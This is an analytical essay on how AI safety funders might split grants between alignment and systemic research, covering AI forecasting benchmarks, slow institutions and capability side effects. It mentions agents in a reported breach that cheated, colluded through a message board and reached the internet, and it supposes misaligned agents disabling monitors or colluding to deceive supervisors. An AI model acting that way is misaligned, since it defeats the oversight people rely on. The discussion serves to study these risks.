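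Suppose a funder expects a mean wait of 2 years without a slowdown and 10 years with one, and gives the slowdown a 30 per cent chance. She should average the chances of being in time across the two cases, which raises systemic research's share of funding from 20 to 29 per cent. About two thirds of the good she can expect from systemic research comes from the case where the slowdown happens, compared with half for alignment. She should therefore choose slow projects that suit a world after a slowdown, when regulators may have new powers and companies may have to accept outside checks. A slowdown would probably also make takeover less likely, because developers would have time to fix their models. That would reduce the weight on alignment more than the weight on systemic research.

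Coefficient Giving plans for both short and long timelines to transformative AI. In 2025 Claire Zabel started a team there to work out what the foundation should do if such AI arrives within a few years. The other AI teams each cover a subject and spread their grants across different timelines. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking now expects transformative AI sooner than he used to, but thinks most of the work is worth doing even if it arrives later than he expects.

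A small donor has less need to spread her own grants across fast and slow projects. If the large funders turn sharply towards projects that produce results within two years, slower work such as alignment theory or a forecasting office may become neglected. She can then put all her money there, even if she thinks there probably isn't much time left. But she needs to be fairly sure that the other funders have left this work short of money and that there will be enough time for her grant to achieve something.

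## Whether institutions can adapt fast enough, with help from forecasting tools

In the running example, systemic research takes four years to reach use because institutions have to adopt its results first. Forecasting tools, one branch of this research, are meant to help officials respond sooner and better to danger, but those same officials have to adopt the tools first, and slow institutions delay that too.

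A forecasting tool lowers the chance of a catastrophe only if four steps succeed. The tool has to give its user a better forecast or analysis than she already had, the forecast has to reach someone with the power to act, that person has to decide differently because of it, and the new decision has to lead to a better outcome. Suppose, with invented figures, that these steps have chances of 50, 40, 10 and 50 per cent, each assuming that the earlier steps succeeded. The chain then works 1 per cent of the time. Perfect forecasts would raise that to 2 per cent at most. Persuading decision makers to act on 20 per cent of the useful forecasts they receive, instead of 10 per cent, would also raise it to 2 per cent, and that step could still improve much further.

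### How well AI systems forecast

Metaculus runs tournaments in which bots and ten professional forecasters answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcomes. The spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions. Metaculus compares a team of the ten best bots with the team of professionals. A score of zero means the two teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

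| Tournament | Bot team's score against professionals | Statistically significant gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The score depends on the logarithm of the probability each team gave to what happened. A score of −20 means that the bots on average gave the true outcome a probability about 18 per cent lower than the professionals did, while −0.26 means about a quarter of one per cent lower. The gap narrowed between mid-2025 and early 2026, and Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* puts the spring score between −4.87 and 2.37 with 95 per cent confidence.

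*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that four of the ten professional forecasters still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so a ministry that picked a bot at random would get much worse forecasts than the best bots' results suggest.

On 5 September 2026 an AI system won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and two others came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cautions that the people who enter aren't necessarily the world's best and that the cup's forecasts extend only four months ahead. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning bot, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and he beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

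A separate test, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from them. Comparing the superforecasters with the top system, Cassi AI's, gave a p-value of 0.41, which means a gap as large as the one observed would be unremarkable if the two were equally good. But the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate from those to compare them with systems answering newer questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) had already claimed parity on ForecastBench, but called the test relatively easy. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns against trusting parity claims based on questions that have already resolved, because information about the answer can leak into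 what the system reads.

Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in defending them. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the superforecasters, who normally discuss questions in teams, worked largely alone and barely updated their answers. It also objects that many of the questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, are unlike anything a decision maker would ask.

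Its more serious complaint is that forecasters can copy market prices. For some ForecastBench questions, they see the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. Forecasts from one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, checked 527 forecasters on the benchmark and found none that had demonstrably beaten the price, after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Matching a market is impressive, but it's little help to a foreign ministry with a question that no prediction market covers.

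The live tournaments and ForecastBench are good evidence that the best AI systems match skilled people on short-range questions with clear answers. Hendrycks gave forecasting a lower tractability score because models at the time were poor at it, and that reason no longer holds. His top score for neglectedness also looks out of date, since startups are competing to improve accuracy and one person with a small budget can beat them.

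### The questions officials would ask

Ministers usually need conditional forecasts, such as what will happen if they sign a treaty compared with what will happen if they don't. Scott Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a test that the Forecasting Research Institute ran about a year before the post, in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute's experts still think the systems are worse than superforecasters at conditional questions, and a new test is under way.

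Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead policymakers about whether a policy works. Suppose countries that sign a treaty limiting military AI go on to have fewer wars. The treaty may have kept the peace, or countries that were already on good terms may have been more willing to sign. A forecast that signatories would have fewer wars would be correct in either case. AI systems could help separate these explanations by splitting the question into hundreds of combinations, such as good relations with a treaty and good relations without one, which would be too tedious for people. Nobody has shown how well this works, so the institute is testing it in the strategy game Freeciv, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows.

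Forecasts about AI have been especially poor. Alexander points out that both human and AI forecasters have underestimated its progress every year, and that this summer they gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics in 2026. These misses could be one large error repeated across related questions, since AI capabilities tend to rise together. Or the usual method, which starts from how often something has happened before, may work badly for a technology that keeps doing new things. In either case, forecasting tools are least trustworthy about AI, the subject a safety funder cares about most, and about events years away, where AI forecasters have almost no track record.

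### Getting the forecast to someone with power

The US government has tried to use prediction markets to improve intelligence forecasting. In 2003 DARPA planned a market in which people could bet on events in the Middle East, but cancelled it almost at once after senators denounced it as gambling on terrorism. From 2010 American intelligence agencies ran a prediction market on their classified network, open to their own staff. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, compared this market's forecasts with the probabilities implied by intelligence reports, as estimated by analysts who read them. The market's forecasts were substantially more accurate.

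The agencies closed the market in 2020 anyway. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2023) traces the market's difficulties mainly to the bureaucracy around it. Intelligence agencies produce written arguments for particular readers, and a number from an anonymous crowd has no obvious place in them. Britain started a similar platform for its own officials the same year.

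AI removes some of the old obstacles to using forecasts. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from the startup FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. AI systems can also explain their reasoning. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, argues in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) that a probability alone was never much help to decision makers, who also need to know why something is likely and what would change that. He thinks AI could answer such questions quickly enough for ordinary use, and that working out how to use forecasts may now be harder than making them.

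Hedge funds have been the quickest to buy AI forecasting tools so far, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, though the startup Mantic has also worked for the British government. A fund can see within weeks whether a forecast made money, but a ministry that avoids a war may never know that it did, so its officials can't easily show that the tool was worth buying.

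### Warnings that people ignored, and some they acted on

Richard Bowen spent more than a year warning his colleagues at Citigroup about risky mortgages and wrote to the bank's executives in 2007, but they did not act in time. *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* (Fox, 2025) adds that Warren Buffett publicly warned about derivatives in 2003, and that social media companies knew how strongly their algorithms shaped what people read. In each case someone was making money from the danger and the public wasn't yet paying attention. OpenAI followed the same pattern when it failed to act after its staff noticed agents getting onto the internet, weeks before the Hugging Face breach.

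These cases are chosen with hindsight, because few people remember warnings that came to nothing. An executive who acted on every alarm would waste a lot of money. But when a calibrated forecaster gives disasters a 10 per cent chance, about nine in ten of them won't happen, and it may still be right to prepare for every one. Politicians and managers who prepare are likely to be blamed for the false alarms, which gives them a reason to wait.

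Distrust can also stop institutions from acting on an accurate forecast. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American and British officials shared intelligence that an attack was coming. Many European governments doubted it, partly because they remembered the false claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. A more accurate model would not have helped a government that had already decided not to believe the people presenting its results.

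One way around this is to agree in advance on what to do. In July 2020 the United Nations released about $5.2 million for people in Bangladesh before floods reached their peak. It had already settled which flood forecast would trigger the payment, so nobody had to argue for it as the water rose. AI companies could similarly commit to stop a training run if the predicted chance of a dangerous capability passed a set level. They would be tempted to dispute the forecast or change the rule once that happened, so an outside body would have to enforce the commitment.

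Some decision tools help people find agreement rather than forecast. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues tested a language model as a mediator with more than 5,000 people in Britain. Members of a small group each wrote their opinion on a political question. The model drafted statements that the whole group might accept, the members ranked and criticized them, and the model revised the favourite. Members preferred the model's statement to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. Their views also moved closer together, which did not happen when people exchanged opinions without a mediator.

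The experiment had a proper comparison group, and the team repeated the result with a representative sample of the public. But its participants had no power over the policies they discussed and gave up nothing by agreeing. A minister negotiating limits on AI must consider voters and the military, and may gain from prolonging a dispute. People can also agree on a mistaken view. The study is reasonable evidence that AI can help people who want to agree, but it is only weak evidence about people who don't want to.

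### How fast governments and companies have moved

The European Commission proposed its AI law in April 2021. The law's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the first will now apply from December 2027. Other responses have been much quicker.

| Response | Started | Took effect | Time |
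|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for high-risk AI | April 2021 | December 2027 at the earliest | At least 6 years 8 months |
| California's law on frontier AI developers | January 2025 | January 2026 | About 1 year |
| OpenAI's first training pause | 20 July 2026 | By 18 August 2026 | Under a month |
| OpenAI's wider pause | 20 September 2026 | By 25 September 2026 | 5 days or less |

Times are measured from the first proposal for the two laws, and from the discovery of an incident for the two pauses. California's row makes the legislators look faster than they were, because the governor had vetoed an earlier, stricter bill in 2024. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that was due to apply from February 2026, but the state's rules on automated decisions now start in January 2027.

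Companies can evidently stop work within days, but they can start again just as fast. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026) describes the first pause, which covered training for deployment and lasted two weeks. Voluntary promises are also quick to make. In September, six companies signed a White House accord that includes outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court. That month, the American and Chinese governments also announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. They could matter a lot in a crisis like the ones described earlier, when a government has hours to decide who attacked it, but they don't yet limit what either country builds.

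Then, in November, American voters gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress. President Trump can still veto bills, and NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) quotes his promise to become "Mr. Veto". Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, counts at least 250 Democratic seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so four Republicans would be enough to get one through. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would need 11 more senators and up to 40 more representatives.

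Even without clearing that bar, Congress can add measures to bills that a president can hardly refuse to sign, such as the defence budget, and question company staff under oath. Leading House Democrats have already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts more hearings from early 2027 and says Congress is now much less likely to override state laws, but that broad legislation may have to wait until after the 2028 election unless a major incident happens first.

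It is hard to tell how much AI affected the midterm results. In one poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to the Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, but more named corruption and the cost of living. Voters also backed restrictions on data centres in 44 of the 45 local and state ballots with complete counts. However, 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and some only dealt with zoning or approvals, according to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*.

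These ballots are an example of a fast response that may not change the outcome. Campaigners mostly talked about electricity bills, noise and the environment. A company that can't build in one state can build in another, and it can improve its models without new buildings. The public noticed the technology and acted on its worries, but if the aim was to prevent a catastrophe, the last step in the chain failed.

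Industry money is funding both sides of the fight over AI rules. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First, which supports stricter rules and has Anthropic's backing, spent more than $63 million, and that ten of its 17 congressional candidates won. Its rival, Leading the Future, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. Leading the Future's win rate was higher mainly because it backed many candidates in safe seats. The people who wrote California's and Colorado's AI laws will both be in the new House.

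### Slow change or too little time

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers, which took about 40 years. A hospital likewise has to test an AI system, change its routines and decide who is liable for mistakes, however clever the model is. On this view, institutions have time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which means preparing society to absorb and recover from harm, because nobody can predict every harm or build a model that is impossible to misuse.

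They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. The 2026 results are still compatible with this, since the best bots have matched professionals but not clearly beaten them. But the prediction looks much less safe than it would have on mid-2025 results, and a few more tournaments could contradict it.

The argument's main weakness is that slow adoption doesn't slow everyone equally. It makes mass unemployment less sudden, but it can make attacks worse, because a criminal group can use a new model on the day it gets access while a water company spends two years getting permission to install the defence. The agents in the Hugging Face attack were still in their developer's own tests, so the attack didn't depend on hospitals or factories redesigning anything.

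Wiblin takes nearly the opposite view of the time available. He thinks companies could fully automate AI research as early as 2027, and that the newly elected Congress will sit during what may be the most important two years for AI. He expects real action only after another shock at least as alarming as the Hugging Face breach. He wants people to draft good laws now because legislators may then have only days or weeks to act, and most will know little about the subject. This applies the Bangladesh method to politics, and it could cut the time to use from years to weeks if people can recover from the shock.

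*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, falls between these positions. It argues that controlling who develops or uses a dangerous capability gets harder as the cost of reproducing it falls and more developers can afford it. Society then has to adapt by avoiding the harmful use, defending against it or limiting the damage afterwards. For example, a government worried about AI-written election propaganda could make fake accounts harder to open, help voters recognize fakes, or prepare a procedure for a disputed result. The paper describes adaptation as a cycle of spotting risks, choosing responses and putting them in place. Forecasting helps mostly at the start of that cycle, whereas the delays in Europe and Washington came at later stages.

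The formula gives very different answers for the two views. Suppose systemic research takes 8 years to reach use and alignment research takes 2. Someone who expects a mean wait of 30 years for transformative AI should give systemic research 36 per cent of the funding, or 66 per cent if she also thinks takeover has only a 1 per cent chance, as a believer in normal technology might. Someone who expects a mean wait of 2 years should give it about 3 per cent. The slowness of institutions is therefore a strong argument against systemic research only for people who expect transformative AI soon. A believer in normal technology may still prefer to spend the money on public services or training for officials, which increase resilience but aren't machine-learning research.

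### Blocked policy as a reason to fund alignment

In March 2025, Fox proposed a different response to slow politics. He thought governments had little to gain from strict AI rules while the public wasn't interested, so they should pay for alignment research in the meantime. He argued that few people would object to this, that it was cheap, and that middle-sized countries could contribute. He estimated that the world spent less than $400 million a year on alignment, and that 11 countries could increase this almost tenfold by adding 1 per cent of their public research budgets. He thought even failure would be useful, because governments would learn that the problem is hard to solve even with a serious effort.

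Some of this is out of date. Coefficient Giving alone now expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, and the public has started paying attention, roughly within the one to three years that Fox predicted. His broad definition of alignment includes control and protection against jailbreaks, the tricks people use to make a model ignore its rules. Much of that would count as monitoring or robustness under the 2021 scheme. The same governments would have to approve his fund, though a research budget is easier to approve than a law that restricts rich companies.

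His point about time is still partly right. A handful of companies can adopt an alignment method, whereas a new defence for power grids may require action from thousands of operators and several regulators. But alignment methods depend on institutions too. If a method makes a model slower or less likely to finish difficult tasks, a company in a close race may leave it out unless a law or an agreement makes its rivals use it. OpenAI had working monitors but hadn't switched them on. A funder who assumes that political deadlock will continue should therefore expect a longer wait for any alignment method that has drawbacks for the companies that use it.

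### Two years or eight

With the other invented inputs of the running example unchanged, including the mean wait of 4 years, the formula gives these shares:

| Alignment's time to use | Systemic research's time to use | Systemic share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 years | 41% |
| 2 years | 4 years | 29.5% |
| 2 years | 8 years | 13% |
| 4 years | 8 years | 20% |
| 8 years | 8 years | 41% |

The EU's duties for high-risk AI will have taken about seven years from proposal to use, so they are a fair guide to the eight-year case. Two years is plausible for a tool that a few willing buyers can install without a new law. The delays cancel out in both the first and last rows, but all the research is worth less than a quarter as much in the last row as in the first.

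A funder who thinks the two-year and eight-year cases are equally likely should give systemic research 29.7 per cent, almost exactly the original share. More than four fifths of the good she expects from it comes from the two-year case, so she should choose projects that don't depend on slow institutions, such as a repair to a software package that many power companies already use. A small funder facing the invented starting split of 80 and 20 should prefer systemic research if it takes less than about six years to be put to use.

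If forecasting tools account for a quarter of the risk reduction that the example credits to systemic research, the systemic share would fall from 29.5 to 24 per cent if they achieved nothing. But a tool that made institutions adopt every kind of safety research one year sooner would make both fields' work 28 per cent more valuable, a benefit the formula leaves out. The intelligence agencies closed a market that was more accurate than their reports, which is a reason to doubt that accuracy alone would speed up adoption.

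A grant for a slightly better forecasting bot is therefore hard to justify when hedge funds will pay for one. The money would probably do more good if it funded tests of conditional forecasts on real policy choices, or a trial in which a ministry agrees beforehand what it will do if a forecast passes a certain level. Alexander suggests AI safety funders as an easier first customer than politicians. They already take forecasts seriously and could use the tools to choose their own grants, but they would be asking about AI, the subject on which the forecasts have been least reliable.

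## Whether systemic research speeds up dangerous capabilities

A tool that helps a ministry predict the likely results of each of its options could also help an AI system with misaligned goals predict the results of its own. Researchers call a gain in general or dangerous AI capability that safety research causes as a side effect a capability externality. The running example has left out these gains so far because it includes only the risk that research removes.

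Some research speeds up general AI progress, which brings transformative AI sooner and leaves less time to put any safety research into use. Other research creates a particular dangerous skill, such as breaking into a power company's network, without making models better at anything else. A grant can also fund work as safety research that a company would have done anyway. This creates no new skill, but it wastes the money and may convince people that someone is dealing with a problem when nobody is.

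### Flaws, forecasts and bargains

The main worry about cyberdefense is that the skill it relies on is also dangerous, since attackers can use the same tools to search for flaws. Claude Mythos Preview, which found flaws for Mozilla to fix in Firefox, was also the first model to take over AISI's simulated company network.

Anthropic didn't need a safety grant to build that model. Hendrycks thinks much cyberdefense research is engineering that doesn't feed back into general models. He also lists the criticism that the area would do good overall only if funders strongly discouraged work on attack capabilities.

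Patching is safer to fund than searching for flaws, although an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the patch repaired, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Formal verification helps attackers even less. It proves mathematically that a program meets its specification, for example that it never reads memory it shouldn't, but the program can still have flaws if the specification is wrong or incomplete. Funders should prefer proofs about important programs to training a model that is better at proofs in general, since that skill is close to general reasoning.

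Planning relies on forecasting, because an agent has to predict the result of each action it could take before it can pick the best one. These predictions are conditional forecasts, the kind that officials need most, so the most useful tool for a minister is also the most useful one for a misaligned agent deciding whether to disable a monitor. Hendrycks calls this branch of research tentative for a related reason, and would discourage the work if it began to improve general capabilities. He lists the objection that prediction is the essence of intelligence, but also notes that forecasting skill and IQ aren't strongly related.

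The 2026 results are fairly reassuring about general progress. The developer of the bot that won a Metaculus Cup spent far too little on it to have trained a new general model. Training a large model from the start to predict the consequences of actions would be more worrying.

Calibration is a safer target than accuracy, but the choice of score matters. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability they gave and what happened (1 or 0), so lower is better. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, split it into two parts:

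Brier score = calibration error + refinement

The calibration error is the squared difference between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If the model is right with frequency q, the refinement term is q(1 − q), which shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Three imaginary models show the effect:

| Confidence | How often right | Calibration error | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
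| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.008 | 0.09 | 0.098 |

The overconfident model in the last row gets a much better Brier score than the perfectly calibrated one in the first. A team paid to improve that score could therefore do so by building a more capable model. Across the chat models in the study, accuracy had a 95.5 per cent correlation with the Brier score, but only a 20.1 per cent correlation with the square root of the calibration error. Improving calibration still carries some risk, since an agent might use it to judge its chances of getting caught.

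Cooperation research has the hardest problem, because the same skill can help or harm. An agent that bargains well has a good idea of the least the other side would accept. It can use this to find a deal that suits both, or to push the other side down to that minimum. A method that lets an agent prove it will keep a promise also lets it prove it will carry out a threat. Agents that are good at reaching agreements can also agree with each other to deceive their supervisors.

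The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had already been using a message board to help one another cheat. Their teamwork seems to have come from ordinary training, so withholding grants from cooperation research won't stop agents from learning to collude. Researchers working on detection also already have collusion to study. For example, they could test whether a monitor notices two pricing agents passing signals in ordinary-looking offers. But penalising the agents whenever the monitor catches them might only teach them to use signals it misses.

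Hendrycks thinks a naive approach to cooperation could just make agents better at games, which would improve their general capabilities. He also points out that collusion often depends on secrecy and lies, while cooperation benefits from openness. Research that makes agents more honest should therefore make collusion harder without hindering cooperation.

### Measuring the side effects

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, ask researchers to measure how a method affects general capability as well as safety. Suppose one training method raises a model's honesty score from 60 to 70 and leaves its mathematics score at 50, while another raises honesty to 75 and mathematics to 60. The first has clearly improved safety relative to capability, but the second's effect on overall risk is uncertain. Hendrycks and Mazeika would like safety research to avoid general capability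 gains altogether where it can. They show that researchers have improved anomaly detection, which warns people when a model meets something unfamiliar, without making the models much more accurate.

Judging projects by their ratio of safety to capability can mislead a funder when the projects differ in size. Suppose a small project removes 0.01 percentage points of risk and adds none, while a large one removes 0.10 and adds 0.01. The small project has the better ratio, but the large one reduces net risk by nine times as much. The formula subtracts the risk added from the risk removed, so a funder who follows it will sometimes pay for work that a more cautious researcher would avoid.

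"Safetywashing" means presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. To find out which benchmarks (standard tests) make this easy, Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and put them on the same scale. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of these scores that differs most between models, and took this sum as each model's capability score. It captured about 71 per cent of the variation between the models. They then ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. The result ranges from −100 per cent, for rankings in reverse order, to 100 per cent, for identical rankings. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means safer behaviour.

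| What the safety benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 79% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31% |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | −67% |
| Lacking hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks | −86% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability, so a developer could raise them by training a bigger model. The last row shows that models' hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks also grows with ordinary progress in capability. Ren and colleagues warn that researchers may describe capability work as safety work to appeal to grantmakers.

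Mislabelled grants make a field look less neglected than it is. Suppose 5 of the 20 units that systemic research receives in the hypothetical starting split pay for work with no effect on risk. If a small funder can recognize and avoid such work, her next grant does a third more good than she thought, because only 15 units fund work that affects risk. If she can't, and a quarter of her own money is wasted too, her grant does as much good as she thought.

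The models in that study are now old, but later work finds much the same pattern. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that a single factor explained 79.4 per cent of the variation in benchmark scores among a recent set of frontier models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks. For some kinds of safety benchmark, including ethics and bias, the models' rankings were more closely related to capability than to their rankings on other benchmarks of the same kind. One widely used bias benchmark works more like a reasoning test. One of its questions might describe a man and a woman who both go to the gym, and ask which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model can miss this because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly.

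Other recent benchmarks seem to measure something more distinct from capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's general quality and its safety. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. But a low correlation with capability doesn't prove that a benchmark measures safety. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused a set of benchmarks whose scores don't rise with capability, and many of them also had little correlation with one another.

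Small samples can also produce patterns that disappear in larger ones. When Wang, Han and colleagues tested AI agents for *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), two safety benchmarks at first seemed to trade off against each other, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. So a grant applicant who has tested half a dozen models can't say much about side effects.

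These correlations show whether more capable models do better on a safety benchmark, but not whether work on the benchmark makes models more capable. Hendrycks treats these as separate questions for every research area. A high correlation mainly suggests that ordinary progress may solve the problem without a grant. To find out whether a method speeds up progress, researchers have to test models with and without it, as Hendrycks and Mazeika propose. None of the benchmark studies does this for cyberdefense, forecasting or cooperation research, so any figure for how much systemic research speeds up capabilities is still a guess.

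### Learning from human feedback

The best-known possible capability externality comes from alignment research. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that because people prefer smarter models, using RLHF on tasks such as summarizing texts and writing code can make models more intelligent in general. MT-Bench's high correlation with general capabilities fits their argument. They would rather train models on lasting human values, such as friendship and knowledge, than on preferences about tasks.

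Christiano defends his early work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He says such research should address real alignment problems and isn't automatically good. But he thought RLHF mattered little to companies' profits at the time, because training models to imitate good examples worked nearly as well. He also thought companies would increasingly have developed RLHF themselves.

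Several readers disagreed in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. One credited RLHF with most of the success of ChatGPT, which had reached an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch. The same reader believed Microsoft had trained its Bing chatbot with the next best method, and thought the result behaved too badly to sell. Others gave more credit to ChatGPT's free and convenient chat window.

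The critic estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Total investment in AI in 2023 was perhaps $200 billion to $500 billion, so this would be an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Someone replied that holding ChatGPT back would probably have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. The critic thought each extra dollar would speed up advanced AI three to five times as much as an average dollar, because more of the extra money would go directly to that goal. All these numbers are quick guesses about one product rather than the research behind it. Still, even people who disagreed strongly about RLHF were arguing about a fairly small part of the total.

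Not all alignment research carries this risk. According to Hendrycks, training a model to avoid gaining power would by default make it slightly less capable, because it rules out some of the model's options. Honesty is also a safer goal than truthfulness, which requires a model to be right about the world and not just to report what it believes. A funder who rejects a cyberdefense project because of its side effects should therefore also ask about the side effects of an alignment project that promises more helpful models.

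### Small budgets and ideas that spread

Safety grants are tiny beside commercial spending. The $1 billion or more that Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026 is about half a per cent of even the low estimate for AI investment in 2023. Safety researchers also aren't trying to speed up AI progress. As an illustration with invented numbers, if they made up 5 per cent of the people who improve AI models, and each added a tenth as much to general progress as each of the others, safety research would speed up progress by roughly half a per cent, or about one week over four years.

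An average like this can hide a rare project with a large effect, and RLHF may be an example. A good idea is easy to copy, and a company can apply it with a budget thousands of times larger than the original grant. If one project in a hundred brings advanced AI forward by four weeks and the rest have no effect, the average is less than a third of a day per project, but a funder who recognizes that project in advance can avoid nearly all the harm.

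A safety project that speeds up dangerous capabilities would probably do so by offering a cheap way to make many kinds of model more useful. Alignment research produces such methods more often than systemic research does. A typical systemic project might produce a tool for checking the software in water pumps, which has few other uses. The exceptions in systemic research are general methods for training agents to plan, prove theorems or negotiate.

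Researchers are only partly excused if someone else would have found the same idea later. If a company would have developed RLHF two years later, the early research still brought its effects forward by two years, including any benefits for alignment.

### When order matters more than speed

Hendrycks and Mazeika take part of their approach from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of differential technological development, which is that people should try to get protective technologies before the dangerous ones they protect against, by speeding up the protective ones or slowing down the dangerous ones. On this view, a project can be worth funding even if it speeds up something dangerous, as long as it speeds up the protection more.

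Suppose attackers will get a new automated hacking tool 18 months before power companies have a defence against it. A research project brings the attackers' tool forward by 3 months and the defence forward by 12. The gap shrinks from 18 months to 9, although it begins 3 months sooner. But if the companies can't install the defence any earlier because they are waiting for a regulator's approval, the same project lengthens the gap to 21 months.

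When a particular defence counters a particular danger, and most of the harm would happen before the defence is ready, the order in which the two arrive matters more than how fast they arrive. Speed matters more when protection depends on things that the research can't hurry, such as new laws. Slow institutions are therefore a reason to worry more that systemic research will speed up dangerous capabilities.

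*Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* discusses deliberately improving the capabilities that help safety most. One proposed project would make language models better at reasoning about questions whose answers nobody can check, as in philosophy. This might help with the parts of alignment research that automated researchers handle worst, but also with many other things.

A comment on *A note about differential technological development* explains why arguments that a capability will help alignment are hard to trust. Most of the ways it might help haven't happened yet, so people can reach almost any conclusion, and they'll want to conclude that their own work does good. A funder can protect herself a little by asking someone who won't receive the grant to estimate the side effects.

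Some researchers also argue that they have to advance capabilities to study the dangers of advanced AI. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that there are plenty of other problems to work on, and that safety researchers can wait for others to build better models. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* partly supports them. It scored safety papers by how much they depended on advances in AI, and found that the share needing frontier models fell from 6.5 per cent in 2023 to 1.9 per cent in 2025. But more capable models often improved the research, and the share needing frontier models was higher, at 7.3 per cent, among the most cited quarter of papers.

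### How the split changes

To include side effects in the formula, a funder takes a field's weight and subtracts the risk the field adds. The discount for arriving late doesn't apply to this harm, which can start as soon as someone uses the idea. The table keeps the running example's other invented inputs. Its first two columns show how much a field adds to the probability of catastrophe each time its spending grows by a factor of 2.72.

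| Added by systemic research | Added by alignment research | Systemic share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 29.5% |
| 0.0005 | 0 | 22% |
| 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 24% |
| 0 | 0.0005 | 33% |
| 0.0010 | 0 | 12% |

When both fields add the same risk, 0.0005, the systemic share still falls, because that is about a third of systemic research's weight and only a seventh of alignment's. If systemic research adds more than roughly 0.0015, expanding it would do more harm than good. At the invented starting split of 80 and 20, a small funder who thinks alignment research has no side effects should switch to alignment once systemic research adds more than about 0.0006.

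The figure of 0.0005, or 0.05 percentage points, would be high if the only side effect were faster general progress. Suppose the safety research now under way will lower the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points on average. If transformative AI is 4 years away on average, losing five weeks would remove about 2.4 per cent of that benefit, or 0.05 points. To do that much harm, the larger systemic field would have to bring transformative AI forward by five weeks, more than the one to four weeks suggested for the release of ChatGPT. Work on patches and forecasts seems unlikely to have that large an effect.

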